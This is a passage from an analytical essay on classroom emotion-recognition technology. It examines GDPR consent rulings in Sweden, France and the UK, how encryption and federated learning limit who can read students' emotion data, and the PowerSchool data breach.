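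If the readings stay with the student, no school can file them or use them to judge a teacher, which answers the argument about reuse. Keeping the readings private also answers much of the argument about intrusion, because no one else learns what the software inferred and the student can dismiss a wrong reading. If she can also switch the camera off without losing marks or help, she is not forced to use it.

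The effect of monitoring on behaviour remains. Han and colleagues showed participants videos of imaginary systems that offered help either as a hint on the screen or by alerting a teacher. When the system monitored faces or eye movements, participants rated their anxiety at 3.93 out of 5 with private hints and 4.50 with teacher alerts. For the same hints with no mention of monitoring, the rating was 2.22. Removing the monitoring therefore reduced anxiety more than keeping the teacher out. The participants were adults, not students using the systems, and all saw the versions without monitoring first, which may have exaggerated the contrast. Reading emotions from faces bothered them no more than tracking their gaze.

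Tutoring software might not need a camera. D'Mello also led a project that anonymously collected the clicks and keystrokes of more than 200,000 students on Algebra Nation, an online mathematics platform, to find patterns associated with boredom or engagement. His team planned a 2019 comparison of the ordinary platform with a version that would respond to signs of boredom or frustration in a student's clicks. Eighth-graders in Florida told Herold that the idea was both "cool" and "creepy", but facial recognition was the only thing they consistently rejected. If clicks alone can show that a student is stuck, a school would find it hard to justify analysing her face as well.

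## Whether students and parents can freely agree

Schools that want to analyse students' faces often start by asking permission, but European regulators and courts have repeatedly found that consent obtained this way in schools was not a free choice. Data-protection law lets schools use personal data on several grounds, and consent is the easiest to explain to families, because the school can say that they signed a letter and nobody forced them to.

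### What counts as consent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or another clear affirmative action. Parents who agree to "smart classroom technology" have not specifically agreed to a weekly report on their daughter's moods. Under Recital 42, one of the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret the regulation, consent isn't free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it without suffering for it. Article 7 requires the controller to be able to prove consent and lets people withdraw it at any time, as easily as they gave it.

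Special category data, the sensitive kinds listed in Article 9, require explicit consent. *North Ayrshire Council's use of Facial Recognition Technology in its schools*, a letter from the regulator, the ICO, to the Scottish council that used face-scanning tills, interprets explicit consent as a clear written or spoken statement that names the sensitive data and is separate from any other permission.

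Two provisions matter most in a school. Article 7(4) concerns tying, where an organisation provides a service only to people who also agree to a use of their data that the service doesn't need, such as a homework app that won't open unless the student turns on an emotion-reading camera. Tying weighs heavily against the consent but is not banned outright. Under Recital 43, consent should not count where a clear imbalance between the person and the controller makes free agreement unlikely in that specific situation, particularly if the controller is a public authority. State schools often fit this description, but the recital leaves room for argument about the situation, and the ICO told North Ayrshire that the law did not bar it from relying on consent.

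Article 8 of the GDPR, on children's consent, applies only when a company or other body offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent. Children can then consent for themselves from age 16, though countries may lower this to 13, as the United Kingdom has. A camera on a classroom wall is not such a service, so Article 8 does not settle who must agree to it. The law firm Farrer & Co's *GDPR and children draft guidance* stresses that the online age limit applies narrowly, and advises schools that children begin to understand their data rights at about 12.

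Families also have to understand what they are agreeing to. Parents often do not know what data schools collect, and long, complex terms make informed consent difficult, according to Education Today's *Informed Consent for Digital Technologies* (2025). Draft Council of Europe guidelines add that even teaching staff can find it too demanding to investigate software well enough to explain it. Emotion recognition is harder to explain than a face-scanning till, because parents have to understand that the software guesses at moods, how often it guesses wrongly, and who will read the guesses.

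Privacy International's *Consent in Schools*, published on 2 December 2026, lists emotion recognition among the technologies that schools are introducing, many of them on the basis of consent. It expands on the group's point that families can rarely change schools, because the same authority often runs nearby schools with similar technology, other schools may charge fees or have a religious character, and home schooling takes skill, money and time.

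Critics have a good argument that consent is not free when a school tells families who object to leave. The argument is weaker if the child can stay in the same class without emotion readings. To show that consent fails there too, critics have to rely on the imbalance of power between the school and the family.

### Decisions on face-scanning in schools

Sweden, France and the United Kingdom each have a leading decision on consent in schools. All three concerned facial recognition, but none of the schools was trying to read emotions.

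In August 2019 Sweden's data-protection authority, Datainspektionen, fined the school board of the northern municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor (about 20,000 euros). A camera had filmed 22 pupils for three weeks as they entered their classroom, and software had matched them to stored photographs to take attendance (*Tillsyn enligt EU:s dataskyddsförordning 2016/679*, 2019). The board expected the system to save 17,280 hours a year at that school.

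The board had taken many of the precautions that defenders of such systems recommend. Guardians gave explicit approval, pupils could withdraw at any time, and those who declined were still counted by the old roll call. The board kept the data on a computer with no internet connection, in a locked cabinet.

The authority held the consent invalid anyway. It reasoned that whether consent is free depends on the relationship between the two sides as well as the options available. Pupils depend on the school for grades, student finance and education, and so for their chances of later work or study. The authority accepted that consent can be suitable for photographs in a school catalogue, but it treated attendance differently because schools have a legal duty to check it and the record matters a great deal to the pupil. It also found that the school could have taken attendance less intrusively.

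The board appealed. According to Computer Weekly's *Sweden's first GDPR fine sets regulatory tone*, the Swedish Association of Local Authorities and Regions supported the appeal, arguing that schools need to test digital technology to learn its limits and should not be fined for it. The authority had already held that the GDPR has no exemption for pilot projects. MLex's *Facial recognition usage by Swedish school* (2021) reported that the Administrative Court of Appeal in Stockholm had rejected the appeal and agreed that the consent was not voluntary.

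In December 2018, the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur in France decided to test facial recognition gates at two upper secondary schools, in Marseille and Nice. The national regulator, the CNIL, objected in October 2019. AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée* (2019) quotes the CNIL's view that the gates were disproportionate, and therefore unlawful, because badge checks were a less intrusive alternative. This objection would have applied even if every pupil had agreed to the gates.

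In February 2020, the administrative court in Marseille annulled the council's decision in *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (Tribunal administratif de Marseille, 2020). It held that the region had no power to launch the trial, because supervising pupils is the head teacher's job. It also rejected the region's plan to obtain consent through a form signed by the pupil or, for minors, a parent. The court held that a signature alone did not guarantee free and informed agreement, since pupils are under the authority of the people who run the school.

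The French court's reasoning is narrower than the Swedish authority's. The court faulted the region for not providing enough guarantees, so a better procedure might have passed, although the judges did not describe one. The Swedish authority thought no procedure could ensure that consent to attendance checks was freely given.

Chelmer Valley High School, a British school in Essex with about 1,200 students aged 11 to 18, introduced facial recognition in its canteen in March 2023. According to ITV News' *Chelmer Valley High School used facial recognition tech on pupils illegally* (2024), the school sent parents a letter with a slip to return if they did not want their child to take part. Until November 2023, the school treated everyone else as having agreed.

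According to the ICO's *Reprimand* (2024), the opt-out consent was invalid because consent requires an affirmative action, and failing to return a slip is not one. Most of the students were also old enough to decide for themselves, so an opt-out that only parents could use deprived them of their own rights. The school formally breached the law by failing to assess the risks before it switched the system on. The ICO imposed no fine, and it welcomed the school's later decision to obtain explicit opt-in consent from students. In effect, it accepted that students can give valid consent to a face-scanning till, under nearly the same legal text that the Swedish regulator applies.

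### From identity to emotion

The Chelmer Valley rule against assumed consent applies equally to emotion recognition, because it concerns how people agree, not what they agree to. The point about dependence also applies, probably with more force. A pupil can often correct a false entry in an attendance register by finding someone who saw her in class. A record of boredom reaches the adults who mark her essays and write her references, and she has no witness to what she felt. It is hard to see how consent to a record of moods could be free if consent to a roll call by camera is not.

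The argument that schools should use less intrusive means is harder to make against emotion recognition than against face-scanning gates. A badge does the same job as a gate, but it can't show which students are confused. A school would still have to explain why a teacher could not find that out without the software.

The requirement of explicit consent may not apply to emotion software that never identifies a student. All three cases involved biometric data used to identify someone, which Article 9 covers. The Department for Education's *Protection of biometric data of children in schools and colleges* (2026), guidance for schools in England, classes biometric data that are not used to identify anyone as ordinary personal data. Ordinary consent is less demanding in form, but it must still be freely given, so the school faces the same problem.

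### Three refusals in a class of 30

Refusing is fairly simple at a lunch till, where the camera photographs one pupil at a time and a child who declines can pay with a card. A camera that scans a whole classroom is harder to avoid. If a school asks the families of 30 children for permission and three refuse, the camera still films all 30.

The school could mask the three children. The simplest way is to black out the area around each child's seat in the picture before the software detects faces. The software doesn't have to identify anyone, but this works only while the children stay in their seats. When one of them walks to the board, the software analyzes her face like any other.

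Masking particular children wherever they sit or move requires facial recognition. If three of 30 children refuse, the school could enrol those three so that the software can recognise and mask them, but it would then hold face templates of the children whose families said no. It could instead enrol the other 27 and discard every face that matches none of them, but the software would still have to measure all 30 faces to find the three who aren't enrolled. Either way, a school that only wanted to read emotions would be identifying children, and would need explicit consent for that.

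Small error rates also add up. At one reading a second, the software has to suppress a total of 8,100 readings of the three children in a 45-minute lesson, so if it failed 1% of the time, it would record 81 readings.

Seating the three students outside the camera's view avoids these problems because the software cannot analyze their faces. But a camera at the front usually covers every good seat, so they might end up in a corner or behind the camera, away from their friends, and everyone in the room would know why. They also couldn't join a group at another table or come to the board without entering the camera's view.

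A separate class without a camera would give the three children a normal lesson, but it would need another teacher and another room. A larger school with four parallel classes of 30, each with three refusals, could instead remove the camera from one of them. The three children who had refused in that class would stay, but the nine from the other classes would have to leave their classmates and perhaps a teacher they liked, and nine children who had not refused would have to move out to make room.

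The last option is to switch the camera off unless everyone agrees. In principle, this does not disadvantage a child whose family refuses, but it could make the system nearly useless. If one family in ten refuses and families decide independently, the chance that a whole class of 30 agrees is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Even if only one in a hundred refuses, the camera would be off in about a quarter of classes. A school that had paid for the equipment would have a strong reason to press the last family to agree.

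Some of the 27 parents who agreed may have done so because they didn't want their child in the corner. The numbers in the French plan were similarly unbalanced. In *Caméras biométriques dans des lycées de la région PACA*, a written question to the French government, Mélenchon put the volunteers at about 100 out of some 1,000 pupils. The court noted that the system would also have tracked the movements of people it had not identified, such as occasional visitors. Declining to enrol might therefore not have kept a pupil out of it.

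If emotion recognition does get help to confused students, students who refuse it lose that help unless the teacher checks on them in some other way. This is awkward for defenders of the technology, because the better it works, the more students lose by refusing.

### When agreement might be real

Defenders can reply that the critics' argument applies too broadly. Parents agree to school trips and class photographs every year, and few people think their consent is invalid because the school has power over the child. A family whose daughter cannot say when she is upset may badly want this software, and a rule that nobody in a school can consent would override that family's judgement.

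Students and parents are most able to choose freely in research studies. An ethics committee independent of the school can review the consent forms and how the researchers recruit. The researchers don't mark anyone's work, the study has an end date, and they can keep individual readings away from teachers. Nguyen's team and D'Mello both obtained consent. The Skellefteå trial is not a counterexample, because the school board ran it itself, with a view to adopting the system. Not every study meets these conditions, however. In Li's trial, the instructor could match the scores to students. Consent to a four-week experiment also doesn't cover routine use the following year.

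Outside research, a school would need an alternative that disadvantages the child as little as possible. The ICO told North Ayrshire Council that it should have made clear that facial recognition was optional for getting lunch, and that the alternatives should have been as easy to use. The council's e-mail had instead announced that the system would be used for "all secondary school pupils". The Lead reports a 2022 finding by the campaign group Defend Digital Me that some British schools made fingerprinting compulsory despite a law requiring consent, and that some gave children on free school meals the impression that they had no choice.

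A camera on each student's own laptop makes a fair alternative much easier to provide, because one student can turn hers off without affecting anyone else. This avoids the masking and seating problems, but she may still worry about what the teacher will think if she turns it off.

The child's own agreement is a further safeguard. Researchers call it assent and ask for it in addition to the parent's legal consent. The parent's consent is not always a reliable substitute. *She's a child, my decision*, based on a small set of interviews in north-east England in 2017, found that parents frequently allowed schools to use their children's information without asking the children, even when the children were old enough to have a view. In England, a child's refusal already overrides a parent's consent to biometric identification, and a school could voluntarily apply the same rule to emotion recognition.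 Assent is more convincing from a fifteen-year-old than from a six-year-old, who may agree to almost anything a teacher suggests.

These conditions meet the Marseille judges' objection better than the Swedish authority's. An outside ethics review and an equally good alternative are the sort of guarantees the judges found missing when consent rested on a signature alone. The Swedish authority objected that pupils depend on the school whenever it monitors them. Emotion recognition could avoid that objection only if, like the school photograph, it had no bearing on a pupil's marks or record. A system whose readings were never used in marks, reports or conversations with parents might qualify, but few schools would pay for one.

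### Encryption on the consent form

Encryption matters to consent because it changes what people are agreeing to. A father might reasonably let a school hold encrypted readings of his son but refuse if anyone who stole a laptop could open them. The consent form should tell him whether the readings are encrypted, in words he understands. North Ayrshire's forms mentioned "encryption" and "AES 256", a widely used encryption standard, and the ICO noted that many parents and children might not know these terms. The forms also named the individual school as responsible for the data, when the controller was the council.

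Encryption can also help people withdraw consent. If the school encrypts each child's readings with a separate key, it can destroy that key when she changes her mind, and nobody will be able to read her record, even on forgotten back-up copies.

Encryption does not make students or parents freer to refuse. If two schools use the same camera and consent form, and both seat children who decline in a corner, but only one encrypts its data, a mother who dislikes the idea of software judging her son's moods faces the same choice at both. The teacher she is afraid of annoying also has just as much power at either school.

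North Ayrshire council told the ICO that there had never been a high risk "to data" because AES-256 encryption had been in place from the start. The ICO replied that the law concerns risks to people's rights and freedoms, which may be different, and that the possible harms included losing access to services or control over one's data. Skellefteå's board had made a similar argument in its risk assessment, citing the offline equipment, the restricted access, the guardians' consent and the deletion after the trial. Datainspektionen did not examine security in that case and imposed the fine on other grounds.

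### Testing whether the choice is free

Researchers could test part of this dispute, most usefully by varying whether the school learns which families refuse. Some families, chosen at random, would return the consent form to the school. The others would return it to an independent body that told the school only how many had refused. The cameras would stay off until the count was complete. If many more families refused when the school could not see their names, then some families sign ordinary forms because they fear the consequences of refusing. If the refusal rates were about the same, the critics' argument from power would be much weaker.

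A similar comparison could offer some classes a laptop camera that each student can switch off and others a seat out of view, which would show how much the alternative matters. Schools that already use such systems could publish how many students refused or withdrew, and whether their marks, seats or treatment by teachers changed afterwards. Chelmer Valley's switch from opt-out to opt-in was a natural experiment of this kind, but the ICO's reprimand does not include figures for how many students agreed once the school asked them.

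Researchers also need to know what children understand. *Talking to children about data and privacy online* (Livingstone, Stoilova and Nandagiri, 2019) lists children's capacity to consent among the gaps in evidence that its project set out to address. For emotion recognition, researchers could ask students and their parents, a week after they agreed, what the software infers, who sees those inferences and how to stop it. If most fourteen-year-olds could answer, it would be hard to argue that only their parents can decide. If most students and parents could not, the consent form had failed to inform them.

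Experiments could not settle whether it is enough for pupils to have a free choice in practice. On the Swedish view, a school should not ask pupils for this kind of permission even if all of them would give it gladly, because the school controls too much of their future. The CNIL would also reject an unnecessary system, however willing the pupils were.

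## What encryption protects, and who can still read the results

A family deciding whether to accept emotion recognition needs to know who could read the results. Encryption lets fewer people read them, but the people students see every day still can.

Suppose a school films a class of 30 and sends the images to a vendor. The vendor's software analyses the faces for emotion on computers rented from a cloud hosting company, and the vendor stores the results there. Teachers, administrators and the education authority view the results on an online dashboard. Without encryption, everyone listed in the table below could read the data. Each column adds a safeguard to those on its left.

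| Who could read the data? | Encryption in transit | Plus encryption at rest | Plus keys held only by the school | Plus computing on encrypted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network eavesdropper | No | No | No | No |
| Thief of a disk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cloud host | Yes | Yes | Only during analysis | No |
| Vendor | Yes | Yes | Only during analysis | No |
| School administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
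| Teacher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Education authority | Yes | Yes | If the school shares the data | If the school shares the data |

Encryption in transit protects data from eavesdroppers as it travels between the school's computer and the vendor's server. The two machines agree on a temporary key before exchanging it, so someone who taps the school's wireless network records only scrambled data. The server unscrambles whatever arrives, so encryption in transit does not stop anyone else from reading the data.

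Encryption at rest protects the records if someone steals a disk from the data centre, because the disk cannot be read without its key. However, the system has to decrypt the records whenever someone loads the dashboard, so the vendor or the cloud host usually manages the key, and both companies can still read all the records.

If the school alone holds the keys, it can encrypt the readings before the vendor stores them and decrypt them on its staff's computers, so the vendor cannot open the stored records. But the vendor's classifier still needs an unencrypted picture of each face, so the vendor or the host could copy the pictures and readings during processing. The education authority has to ask the school for the stored records instead of the vendor, which is a small obstacle where the authority runs the schools, as in North Ayrshire.

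Computing on encrypted data also protects students' pictures during processing, because the vendor's software can analyze the images without decrypting them. Teachers and administrators can still read the results whatever encryption is used, because the school bought the system for that purpose.

### Calculating on an encrypted face

Homomorphic encryption, one way to compute on encrypted data, uses three operations: Enc encrypts the data x, Eval carries out a calculation f on the encrypted data, and Dec decrypts the result with a secret key. Its defining property is:

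Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x)

The key holder gets the same answer as if the computer had calculated on the original data.

A small example shows how this is possible. Ao and Boddeti (2025), in *CryptoFace*, use a scheme called CKKS, which hides a message m with a secret key s, a random number a and a small error e. In simplified form:

Enc(m) = (c₀, c₁) = (m − a·s + e, a)

Dec(c₀, c₁) = c₀ + c₁·s = m + e

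Suppose the school's secret key is 9, and one student's boredom score is 70 out of 100. With a = 12 and an error of e = 1, the encrypted score is (−37, 12). Another student scores 20, which with a = 5 and e = 1 becomes (−24, 5). The server adds the two pairs and gets (−61, 17) without learning either score. The school then computes −61 + 17 × 9 = 92, close to the true total of 90. Real systems replace these small numbers with polynomials that have thousands of coefficients, so that nobody can guess the key. They also keep the error tiny compared with the message, but in CKKS the decrypted result still only approximately matches the result of the same calculation on unencrypted data.

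The server can also multiply encrypted numbers, and a neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications. Engineers have to approximate the other steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, with formulas that use only these two operations. The server can do only a limited number of successive multiplications before it has to refresh the encrypted data, a step called bootstrapping. According to Ao and Boddeti, bootstrapping is about a hundred times slower than multiplying two encrypted values.

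Suppose a classroom camera films a girl yawning. A computer at the school finds her face, crops it and shrinks it to a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels. It encrypts the 4,096 brightness values with the school's key and sends them to the vendor. The vendor's server runs the classifier on the encrypted values, and the intermediate results and final scores stay encrypted, so the vendor's staff could not tell whether the girl was yawning or laughing. The server returns the encrypted scores, the school decrypts them, and the teacher's dashboard shows "bored, 0.7".

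Here x is the student's face, f is the classifier and f(x) is the emotion score. The mathematics guarantees that whoever holds the key can decrypt f(x). The school also has x, because its own camera took the picture.

Ao and Boddeti built a complete encrypted facial recognition system. The server compares an encrypted face with an encrypted record and sends back an encrypted result, which only the client can decrypt. When someone unlocks her own phone, she is the client, and the system protects her data from the company. In a classroom, the client would normally be the school, so the school could read the results, and the encryption would protect its data from the vendor.

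Some systems encrypt only part of the process. *CipherFace* (2025) applies homomorphic encryption only to the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a face. Computing the embedding takes 1,591 milliseconds, and all the encrypted steps add about 38 milliseconds, or 2.4 per cent. Encryption adds so little time because the software has already analysed the unencrypted face. In Luján-Mora's emotion-detection trial on students' own devices, AES-256 encryption protected the model updates on their way to a central server. A school considering a system advertised as encrypted should therefore ask which steps are encrypted.

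### Accuracy and speed

Encryption reduces accuracy very little. *Spontaneous expression classification in the encrypted domain* (2014) reported that a simple classifier recognised facial expressions as accurately on encrypted images as on ordinary ones.

*Privacy-Preserving Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pentyala, Dowsley and De Cock, 2021) describes the closest published match to a classroom system. The system sorts short video clips into the same seven emotions as the Hanoi school system, using secure multi-party computation, a method that splits the data among several servers. The ordinary version classified 56 per cent of 132 test clips correctly and the private version 56.8 per cent, a difference of one clip. The clips show actors performing emotions, so neither figure is strong evidence of how accurate the system would be with real pupils.

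*SecFePAS* (Batool, Anwar and Mann, 2024) combines homomorphic encryption with multi-party computation to estimate a patient's pain from the face. Its best network chose the right one of four pain levels about 85 per cent of the time. However, all the frames came from videos of 25 adults, and frames of the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, so the network might do worse on people it was not trained on.

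More recent work has concentrated on speed. Cha, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Encrypted Emotion Recognition Using Homomorphic Encryption*, took a third of a second per prediction on a graphics processor. Their accuracy was 96.7 per cent with encryption and 96.6 per cent without, but they tested on sensor data, not classroom faces. Changke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NPUFHE*, classified encrypted pictures of everyday objects on a chip designed for AI with 92.21 per cent accuracy, against 92.41 per cent without encryption. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) reports that encryption lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 92.2 per cent for the same type of network, and from 76.5 to 74.4 per cent for a deeper one.

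The table applies these speeds to one lesson with 81,000 readings, assuming that a single set of machines works through them one after another.

| System | Input | Time per reading | Time for 81,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, no encryption | Pupils' faces | Under 0.001 seconds | About a minute |
| Cha and colleagues | Sensor data | 0.33 seconds | 7.5 hours |
| Pentyala and colleagues, three servers | Actors' faces | 1.3 to 1.9 seconds | 30 to 42 hours |
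| *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* | Pictures | 8.35 seconds | 8 days |
| Changke and colleagues | Pictures of objects | 9.87 seconds | 9 days |
| Batool and colleagues | Patients' faces | 63.6 seconds | 60 days |

The systems use different networks and hardware, so the table gives only a rough idea of processing times. The range for Pentyala and colleagues comes from dividing their 13.12 seconds per clip by the seven to ten frames they analysed in each. They also report about half a second per frame, which doesn't fit those figures but would still mean more than 11 hours per lesson. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* reaches 8.35 seconds per image only by processing 256 images together, which takes about 36 minutes, so most results would arrive too late to help a confused student in the same lesson.

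A vendor could add machines to keep up with 30 readings a second. Cha and colleagues' method would need ten graphics processors per classroom, and Changke and colleagues' method would need nearly 300 chips. Batool and colleagues' system would also have to move 1.8 gigabytes between camera and server for each reading, or about 146 terabytes per lesson.

The slowness of encrypted computation might push schools towards taking fewer readings. Batool and colleagues select one frame every five seconds and skip those in which little has changed. Even without the skipping, the same interval in the classroom would cut the 81,000 readings to 16,200. This would reduce the intrusion, but only as a side effect of slow computation, which may get faster. *Encrypted Machine Learning*, a Michigan State University talk, puts fully homomorphic encryption at about 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation.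 But Changke and colleagues cut the time per image from 811 seconds on a conventional processor to under ten on their chip. Critics would therefore be unwise to rely on encrypted emotion recognition being impractical. The school would receive f(x) however fast the computation ran.

### Splitting the data or sealing the processor

Secure multi-party computation hides data by splitting them into random-looking pieces. Pentyala and colleagues divide each number into three shares that add up to it, ignoring multiples of a fixed number. If the fixed number is 256, for example, a pixel with brightness 142 could become 37, 201 and 160, which add up to 398, or 142 after subtracting 256. Each of three servers receives two shares, so no server can work out the pixel alone. Together the servers run the classifier on the shares, then send the pieces of the answer to the owner of the video.

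Any two of these servers could combine their shares and recover the picture. The method therefore protects students only if different organisations run the servers and do not collude. A vendor that ran all three could read everything. A two-server version, in which neither operator has to trust the other, took 512 seconds to process a clip of three to five seconds, compared with 13 seconds for three servers. A stronger version that also protects against a server that breaks the rules took more than two hours.

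Protected hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, is a sealed area inside a processor. The processor decrypts the image only inside this area, where the computer's operator cannot see it. The classifier works on unencrypted data there, so it can run much faster than under homomorphic encryption, but the school has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a flaw in its protection. Homomorphic encryption does not remove every weakness either. *A Review of Homomorphic Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Biometrics* warns of side-channel attacks, in which an intruder infers secrets from information such as how long a computation takes.

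### How many of the 81,000 readings the school sees

With encryption in transit and at rest, the vendor and the school can each read all 81,000 readings from the lesson. If only the school holds the keys, the vendor cannot decrypt the stored readings, but it could still copy each one as its software produces it. Homomorphic encryption prevents the vendor from seeing any of the readings. So does multi-party computation if the servers do not collude, and protected hardware if its security is not broken.

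The school can read all 81,000 under every one of these methods.

The designers of these systems generally intend the institution using them to see the results. Batool and colleagues state that the healthcare provider needs the patient's data, while the company that trained the network does not. Their camera receives the pain score and alerts staff if it is high. That is sensible in a hospital, where a patient in pain usually wants a nurse to come, but a pupil who hides her boredom does not want staff alerted to it. Cha and colleagues present encrypted emotion recognition partly as an answer to surveillance at work, but it could protect employees from their employer only if the employer did not hold the key.

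To reduce the number of individual readings the school sees, the designers have to change what the system calculates or who receives the result. In the small example above, the school decrypted the sum of two students' scores and learned neither score. A server could add up the encrypted scores of all 30 students and return only the total. At one total per second, the school would see 2,700 class totals per lesson and no individual readings.

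Encryption would then prevent school staff from looking up an individual student's scores. The vendor would store those scores without being able to decrypt them, and the school would have the key but not the scores. This works only if the vendor refuses to give the school the individual scores and staff cannot access the camera images. Otherwise the school could decrypt the scores or run an ordinary classifier on the images.

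Designers can also limit the output without advanced cryptography. *Privacy-Preserving Region-Level Classroom Engagement Analytics for Teacher Reflection* (2026) describes a tool that reports engagement by classroom area instead of by student, using timelines and heat maps. Four middle school teachers assessed it, and their answers suggest that such maps can help teachers decide which moments of a lesson to review. If an area contained only one student, though, the area's result would show that student's engagement.

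### The PowerSchool breach

PowerSchool, an American company, sells a student information system that schools use to manage grades and attendance. Its December 2024 breach is probably the best evidence that encrypted storage helps little once an intruder has a login.

One employee's password was enough to get in, so the intruder did not have to break any encryption. Education Week (2025) reported that the intruder used a "compromised credential" for PowerSource, the portal where schools get help with the company's products. The credentials belonged to a maintenance account, according to the trade news site SecurityWeek. SecurityInfoWatch's *PowerSchool data breach endangers the personal information of millions of students* (2025) adds that a "maintenance access" function helped the intruder extract the data. The law firm Proskauer points to a lack of multifactor authentication, which asks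 for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

PowerSchool discovered the intrusion on 28 December, but TechTarget reported that an investigation by the security company CrowdStrike found signs of it from as early as 19 December. Someone had already used the same support credentials on 16 August. According to Daily Security Review's *PowerSchool Hacked Way Back in August, Before December’s Data Breach*, CrowdStrike could not tell whether this was the same intruder. The surviving logs did not go back far enough to show whether that person had reached student records.

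PowerSchool has not confirmed how many people the breach affected. Daily Security Review, citing unnamed sources, gives figures of 62,488,628 students and 9,506,624 teachers in 6,505 school districts. That is about 72 million people, the total the attackers claimed, according to the security news site teiss. The two figures may therefore have the same source, and the attackers had a reason to exaggerate. The stolen records included names, dates of birth, medical information and Social Security numbers, which Americans use for tax and credit. Several districts told SecurityWeek that the attackers had taken all their historical data, which would include records of students who had left.

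Encrypting the disks would not have prevented this theft. When a support technician opens a student's record, the database decrypts the data and sends back a readable page. It does the same for anyone else who uses the technician's password, because the login is the same. Encryption in transit would not have prevented it either, because it only stops outsiders from reading the records on their way to whoever is logged in.

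An intruder with a maintenance password for a classroom emotion database like that of Ainebyona and colleagues could copy a year of a child's recorded moods as easily as the PowerSchool intruder copied dates of birth.

Keys held only by the schools might have greatly limited the breach. If each district had encrypted its records with its own key, the intruder with the support password would have obtained only unreadable data from the 6,505 districts. Stealing one district's key would have exposed about 9,600 students on average, instead of 62 million. The drawbacks are that the vendor could no longer open a record to fix an error, and a district that lost its key would lose its records. Someone who stole a teacher's password could still read the records that teacher could see, but no others.

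### Real protection, and its limits

Theft of children's data is common, and anything that prevents it is worth having, because identity thieves can use a child's details for years before anyone checks her credit record. In October 2026, *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach* (Blume, Khouri and Kaleem, 2026) reported an attack on Educational Testing Service, which manages California's compulsory school tests. Weeks later, Frontline Education, which serves American school districts, told regulators that an August breach had affected more than three million staff and students (Kovacs, 2026, *Over 3 Million People Hit by Frontline Education Data Breach*). The attackers had used a flaw in another company's software (Arghire, 2026, *Frontline Education Data Breach Impacts Over 1.3 Million*).

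A vendor that receives only encrypted faces also can't train its next product on them or sell them, and its employees can't browse them. If the police want a child's record, they have to go to the school, which knows the child and can object. These protections matter more because schools often keep their suppliers after a breach. *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again it has little regard* (Haimson, 2026), a post by a student-privacy campaigner, reports that New York City's education panel voted in late October 2026 to extend a contract with PowerSchool for reporting absent teachers. Parents who distrust a vendor may find encryption more dependable than the school's willingness to switch.

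Encryption does not stop an intruder who has a valid password, but deleting data limits what that intruder can find. In June 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, ordered the software company Illuminate to improve its security and limit how long it keeps data. GovTech's *FTC Orders Illuminate to Improve Security, Limit Data Retention* (2026) reports that the order followed a breach involving 10.1 million students. The PowerSchool intruder could not have taken former students' records if the districts had kept only those of current students.

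Encryption has no bearing on whether the school should film the class. It could even lead more schools to film their classes, by removing the risk of a leak as a reason to refuse.

Homomorphic encryption hides a student's face from the vendor, but the system still infers her mood, and the school receives the result, such as "bored, 0.7". If that reading is wrong, the error remains after decryption, and the vendor cannot look at the image to find out why.

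Authorised people can still use a reading however they like once they have decrypted it. Access logs show afterwards who opened which record, so a school can discipline staff who had no good reason to look.

Encryption does not stop reuse either. A head teacher who can decrypt September's readings for their original purpose can open them with the same key in June to decide which pupils may take advanced mathematics.

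## What processing on the student's device keeps private

A school can also protect students' video by never collecting it. With on-device processing, a student's laptop downloads a trained classifier, runs it on each webcam frame and then deletes the frame. Ordinary laptops can do this. *Real-time estimation of overt attention from dynamic features of the face* (2024) describes a network that estimates attention mainly from eye movements and is light enough to run on the student's side. Its developers claim only that this mitigates "some of the privacy concerns" about monitoring online students.

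Developers often combine on-device processing with federated learning, which trains a shared model on data from many devices without collecting the data, but the two techniques send different information off the student's device.

### Training on many laptops

In the usual procedure, as the EDPS (2025) describes it, a server sends the same model to every device. Each device trains its copy on its own data, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the input affects the network. The devices send back their new weights, or the changes, and the server combines them into one model and sends that out again. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the model performs well enough.

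Training needs labelled examples, so somebody has to enter on the laptop what the student was feeling. The student might press a button when she notices that her mind has wandered, and the software would label the last ten seconds of video as mind-wandering.

The standard way to combine the results is a weighted average:

w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight on device k after local training, nₖ is the number of examples that device used, and n is the total number of examples. Suppose one weight sets how much drooping eyelids count towards "bored", and it starts at 0.50 on three laptops. Laptop A trains on 10 clips and ends at 0.60, B trains on 30 clips and ends at 0.40, and C trains on 60 clips and ends at 0.70. The server computes:

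w = 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.06 + 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.60

No clip has left a laptop, but each laptop has sent the server a weight whose value depends on what its camera recorded. A real network has thousands or millions of weights.

A school can keep video on the device without federated learning. A vendor could train its classifier on paid volunteers and install the finished model on students' laptops, which would then send nothing back. Federated learning helps the vendor adapt the model to real students, but it requires their laptops to send regular updates.

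### Hiding one student's contribution

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the total without seeing any single laptop's contribution. Each pair of laptops agrees on a random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. Say A and B choose 5, A and C choose 2, and B and C choose 7, and the first laptop in each pair does the adding. The server receives:

- from A: 0.06 + 5 + 2 = 7.06
- from B: 0.12 − 5 + 7 = 2.12
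- from C: 0.42 − 2 − 7 = −8.58

The random numbers cancel, so the total is still 0.60. Real systems choose these numbers from such a large range that a single masked value reveals nothing to the server.

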